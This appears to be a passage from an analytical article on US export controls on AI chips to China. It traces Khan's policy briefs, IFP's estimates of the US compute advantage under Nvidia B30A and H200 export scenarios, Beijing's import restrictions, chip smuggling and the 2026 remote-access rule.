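The United States imposed its controls several months before Japan and the Netherlands announced theirs, which was roughly what Khan had advised against. However, he had also argued that restricting American equipment might persuade those two governments to restrict their lithography machines. The order of events fits that argument, although it doesn't show that the American controls persuaded them.

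None of this shows that Khan wrote any part of the 2022 rule, and no published source credits him with it. Several of the shared ideas were older than his brief, including the direct product rule and limits on EUV machines. Others could also have chosen the 16 nm limit without reading Khan's work, since it was an obvious technical boundary. Chipmakers adopt a new transistor structure at about that node and need different equipment to make it.

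### Too strict and too slow

Industry groups and Republican senators thought the Diffusion Rule went too far. TechNet, which represents technology executives, told Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, that overly broad controls would weaken American innovation and give up markets to competitors, including China. In April 2025 seven Republican senators urged Lutnick to withdraw the rule, arguing that countries facing limits would buy cheap Chinese substitutes or build their own technology. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" when it announced the rescission.

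A shortage of Chinese chips weakens the senators' argument about substitutes in the short run. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate subcommittee that production of American-designed AI chips was probably about a hundred times China's. Countries that couldn't buy enough American chips would therefore have struggled to replace them with Chinese ones. The argument is stronger in the long run, because limits on American sales would give Chinese companies customers and a reason to expand. Nobody can test either claim against the rule's results, because the government dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

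The Trump administration promised a simpler replacement. Commerce has since denied reports that it was bringing the rule back and said it wanted large buyers of AI chips to invest in American AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

Other critics thought the Biden administration had done too little. In their October 2023 letter, McCaul and Gallagher accused BIS of failing to act on information Congress had given it. They also challenged Raimondo's September statement that there was no evidence SMIC could make advanced chips in large numbers.

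The Congressional Research Service lists gaps that support some of this criticism. AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, stayed on a list of approved buyers until December 2024. Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make HBM, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025. That month BIS added to the Entity List Chinese firms accused of supplying controlled equipment to SMIC. If the accusation is true, it is evidence against Khan's 2021 view that Chinese companies were unlikely to divert such machines.

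Chhabra, by then head of national security at the AI company Anthropic, testified on 2 December 2025 that the Biden administration's action had not been "decisive or rapid enough". He said its agreements with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had come too late to stop Chinese companies from stockpiling equipment. Because the United States acted before its allies were ready, its rule warned Chinese fabs of what was coming while they could still buy Dutch and Japanese machines. Waiting for a joint agreement, as Khan had recommended, might have avoided the warning but would have left American equipment on sale for longer.

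Chhabra still thought the October 2022 controls had meaningfully constrained China's AI development, and he wanted stricter ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would benefit from limits on their computing power. Chhabra's criticism of the delays is more persuasive than his case for new controls, because he was one of the senior officials responsible for the policy.

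## Reports on selling Nvidia chips to China

By October 2025 Khan had left government and was publishing at IFP. IFP lists three reports by him, all from the last three months of that year. The first, published on 21 October, proposes a coordinated government effort to secure America's supply of rare earths. He wrote the other two, on whether the United States should sell China better Nvidia chips, with Georgia Adamson, Tao Burga and Tim Fist.

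In April 2025, the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, Nvidia's cut-down chip for China, then allowed them again in July, as Feith (2026), a former technology director at the National Security Council, later told a Senate committee. In August, President Trump said he might also allow China to buy a weakened version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips. Press reports described such a chip, the B30A. Khan and his coauthors estimated the effect of selling the B30A in IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), published on 25 October.

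### Half the performance at half the price

Nvidia's flagship, the B300, has two processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) and eight stacks of HBM. The B30A would reportedly have one die and four stacks, giving it half the performance. Nvidia was expected to charge about half the price. The B30A would still be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20.

A weaker chip is only a small handicap if the buyer can connect more of them. AI companies train their systems on clusters of thousands of chips, so a Chinese company could buy two B30As for every B300 an American rival bought. The authors therefore compared the cost of whole clusters with the same peak performance:

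- **Servers.** They estimated the price of an eight-chip server at $293,000 for the B30A and $530,000 for the B300. Two B30A servers would cost about 1.1 times as much as one B300 server.
- **Networking.** Twice as many chips need about twice as much networking equipment.
- **Energy.** A B300 server draws 2.4 times as much power as a B30A server, so two B30A servers would use about 0.8 times as much.

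Servers account for 71 per cent of the cost of a B300 cluster, networking for 19 per cent and energy for 10 per cent. With server costs 1.1 times as high, networking costs doubled and energy costs 0.8 times as high, the B30A cluster would cost about 1.24 times as much overall. The authors thought Chinese subsidies could easily cover the difference.

The server prices are rough because the authors inferred them from the prices of older chips, but the conclusion doesn't depend on exact prices. If B30A servers cost a fifth more than the authors assumed, the cluster would still cost only about 1.4 times as much.

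### The compute advantage

The authors then estimated America's compute advantage, which is the AI computing power the United States gains in a year divided by what China gains. They converted different chips into B300-equivalents based on their processing power.

They expected US firms to produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026, up from 3.67 million in 2025. These chips are designed by American firms but mostly manufactured in Taiwan. To get the 2026 figure, they assumed the world's stock of Nvidia AI chips would grow 2.3 times during the year, then scaled up Nvidia's output to include other American designers. If China got none of these chips, American buyers would take 75 per cent, or 5.17 million, and buyers in partner countries would take the rest.

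Five estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, or 1 to 4 per cent of the American total. For 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis expected 62,000 and Bloomberg expected 160,000. The report's estimate for all Chinese designers, 167,000, is the average of those two forecasts plus 50 per cent for designers other than Huawei. Dividing 5.17 million by 167,000 gives an advantage of about 31 to 1.

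The figure of 31 is uncertain. SemiAnalysis's estimate for Huawei alone would raise it to about 56, and Bloomberg's would lower it to about 22.

Smuggling makes a bigger difference. The authors assumed that China would smuggle 4 per cent of American output, the share they calculated for 2024 from an outside estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled that year. That would give China another 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than its own production, and cut the advantage to between 11 and 12.

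Legal exports could reduce it much further:

| Scenario for 2026 | American chips reaching China | US advantage if chipmakers can expand supply | US advantage if they cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports or smuggling | None | 31 | 31 |
| Smuggling only | 4% of planned US output | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative exports | 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline exports | 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
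| Aggressive exports | 45% of all US firms' planned output | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

(For the 1.6 scenario, the report's text has China buying 31 per cent of planned output, but the result only follows from 45 per cent.)

The results depend mainly on how much China would buy. The 26 per cent figure is the share of Nvidia's revenue that came from China before the 2022 controls. The 45 per cent figure is based on 2024, when several foreign toolmakers got well over 40 per cent of their revenue from China as it stockpiled equipment. A Chinese lead would also require companies such as Google and Amazon to sell China chips that they normally only rent out. The report calls that scenario extreme, so the 1.1 is better read as an outer limit than a forecast.

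The advantage covers only chips made in one year, not those already installed. Chips in an American company's data centre count as American, even if a Chinese company is renting them.

### The H200

After Trump decided in November not to allow exports of the B30A, attention turned to the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, published on 7 December, Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) argued that the H200 was still a very capable chip. It was almost six times as powerful as the H20, and 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Hopper chips.

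For training, they estimated that the H200 offered about 70 per cent of the B300's performance per dollar. Matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers. With rental prices as a guide, their figures imply 1.23 times the server cost, 2.25 times the networking cost and 1.5 times the energy cost. With the same weights as before, the H200 cluster costs about 1.45 times as much, which they round to 50 per cent more.

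The comparison depends on how precise the calculations are. Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which are faster to process but cause more errors, while Hopper chips need at least 8 bits. A B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. AI companies weren't yet using this extra speed for training at scale, so the paper gave two figures for the advantage without exports or smuggling: 21 if Blackwell chips ran at 8 bits, and 49 if companies made full use of 4 bits. The earlier figure of 31 falls in between because it included only part of Blackwell's extra speed at 4 bits.

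With unrestricted H200 sales, the U.S. advantage would fall to 6.7 at best. At worst, it would shrink to a narrow lead of 1.2 according to the report's summary, or 1.3 according to its main text.

The H200 is less competitive for running some finished AI systems. Nvidia advertised Blackwell as 30 times better at this. The authors divided that figure by 2 to adjust for differences in number formats, by 3.5 for networking and by 2.5 for price, which left Blackwell 1.7 times better. But the networking adjustment assumes that Chinese buyers could link H200s in large groups, a setup Nvidia no longer appears to sell. Industry experts told the authors that without that setup, the H200 would be 2.5 to 5 times less cost-effective for typical large models.

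### Would sales slow Huawei?

Supporters of exports argue that Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's chips instead of Huawei's, leaving Huawei with less money and fewer customers. Khan and his coauthors answered that Huawei could sell everything it made anyway, because Chinese demand far exceeded Chinese supply. American chips, they argued, would add to China's computing power without replacing domestic ones.

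They blamed the shortage on manufacturing. An estimated 5 to 20 per cent of Huawei AI chips were usable, compared with a likely 60 to 80 per cent for Blackwell. China made almost no HBM in 2025, and its expected output for 2026 was enough for only about 55,000 B300-equivalents. China could therefore reach their figure of 167,000 only with foreign memory, such as the South Korean HBM that Huawei had stockpiled. Every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found a processor die from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

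The authors also expected Beijing to create artificial demand for Chinese chips, for example by keeping American ones out of critical infrastructure. Huawei would then have customers regardless of what the United States sold.

In a footnote, they considered a stronger version of the objection, that a complete ban on American chips might push China's best AI developers to improve Huawei's unreliable software. They accepted that this was plausible but said it was already happening, since the Chinese government had made DeepSeek work with Huawei even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips. They added that better software would be of little use if Huawei couldn't make enough chips.

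This is a good answer for the next year or two, but it gets weaker if Chinese chip production grows. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the economic research firm Rhodium Group, estimated that under strict American enforcement, the United States would have 17 times as much total available computing power as China by 2030 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grew quickly.

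ITIF takes the other side. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, Castro (2026) warned that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and preferred targeted enforcement. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) made a similar point about losing the world's largest chip market, but it also relied on the claim that AI progress had plateaued. That part of the argument has failed because progress continued quickly in 2026, though the loss of sales is still a real cost.

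### Khan's change of position

In 2021 Khan wanted governments to permit most commercial chip sales to China. By late 2025 he and his coauthors were arguing that minimising exports of powerful AI chips was the best short-term way to preserve the American advantage. They made no general exception for civilian buyers.

Neither report mentions his earlier position or explains why he changed it. In 2021, he wanted to keep China dependent on imported chips. In the IFP reports, he and his coauthors doubted that chip sales would do that and were concerned with the total computing power China could get.

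He still thinks chipmaking equipment matters most in the long run. The B30A report recommends barring all exports of DUV immersion lithography machines to China. Governments already restricted most of these machines, but ASML could still sell most Chinese buyers a less advanced model, the NXT:1980, which can make 7 nm processors and advanced HBM. Chinese firms were reportedly testing their own 28 nm immersion machine. The report predicts that turning the prototype into a commercial product will take years, and notes that ASML sold its first immersion machines in 2003, 15 years before TSMC used more advanced ones for 7 nm production.

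### Approval in Washington, resistance in Beijing

The administration approved H200 exports in December 2025, shortly after the second report came out. In January 2026, BIS issued a rule under which it would consider licences case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exports could not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and exporters had to certify that the sales would not leave American customers short. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), which IFP does not list among Khan's work, describes the rule in detail.

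IFP estimated that the rule could allow sales of up to one million chips, equivalent to about 260,000 B300s. Based on the October report's production figures, selling them all would reduce the American advantage from 31x to about 12x, not counting smuggling. Unlimited B30A sales would have reduced it to 4x or less, so a limit on quantity can protect much of the advantage even when exports are legal.

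IFP also found strong evidence that chipmakers couldn't simply expand supply. TSMC's chief executive had said that demand for 3 nm production was three times capacity, and the three main HBM makers had sold out through 2026. Making 100,000 new H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's B200s, a more powerful Blackwell chip, and deprive American customers of 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. IFP was less sure that selling existing stock would hurt American customers, since few of them were still buying Hopper chips.

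Few H200s reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

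Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company's interim chief executive gave no reason. The US had approved ten Chinese buyers, but China was restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

At the reported price of $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 90,000 H200s, or roughly 24,000 B300-equivalents. That is about a seventh of what Khan and his coauthors expected China to make in 2026. The chips in Hong Kong had almost as much computing power as all of that expected output.

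Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia imports support the authors' view that China would protect demand for its own chips whatever the United States did. But the authors had also expected such restrictions to be short-lived or scaled back because China needed the computing power, and they underestimated how much Beijing would give up.

The export scenarios never happened, but Feith cited IFP's production estimates to senators in June 2026. He used the figures for American and Huawei output that year to argue that computing power was China's main chokepoint, and urged the senators to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would put limits on exports of the most capable chips into law. He also supported the MATCH Act, which would press allies to align their controls on chipmaking equipment.

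### Smuggled and rented chips

China has probably gained far more computing power from smuggling than from legal H200 sales. Feith cited an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, about 660,000, was around a third of China's total computing power. In March 2026 federal prosecutors alleged a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia.

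*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. That is enough power for roughly 1.2 million H200s, based on the server figures in the H200 report and before allowing for cooling. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped, so the gap suggests that servers are arriving through other countries. Some are ordinary servers that need no licence, but those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contained AI chips.

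Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, a problem Khan had raised in his 2021 brief. BIS responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 200 B300s. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

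Rhodium Group estimated that strictly enforcing rules against smuggling and remote access, and ending H200 licences, would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027 from sixfold to twelvefold. These figures are lower than IFP's partly because Rhodium compares all the computing power installed in the United States with everything Chinese firms can use, including rented chips. Rhodium thought a muddled policy was more likely than full enforcement. Nanos and colleagues note that the rules still allow a Chinese company to build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.
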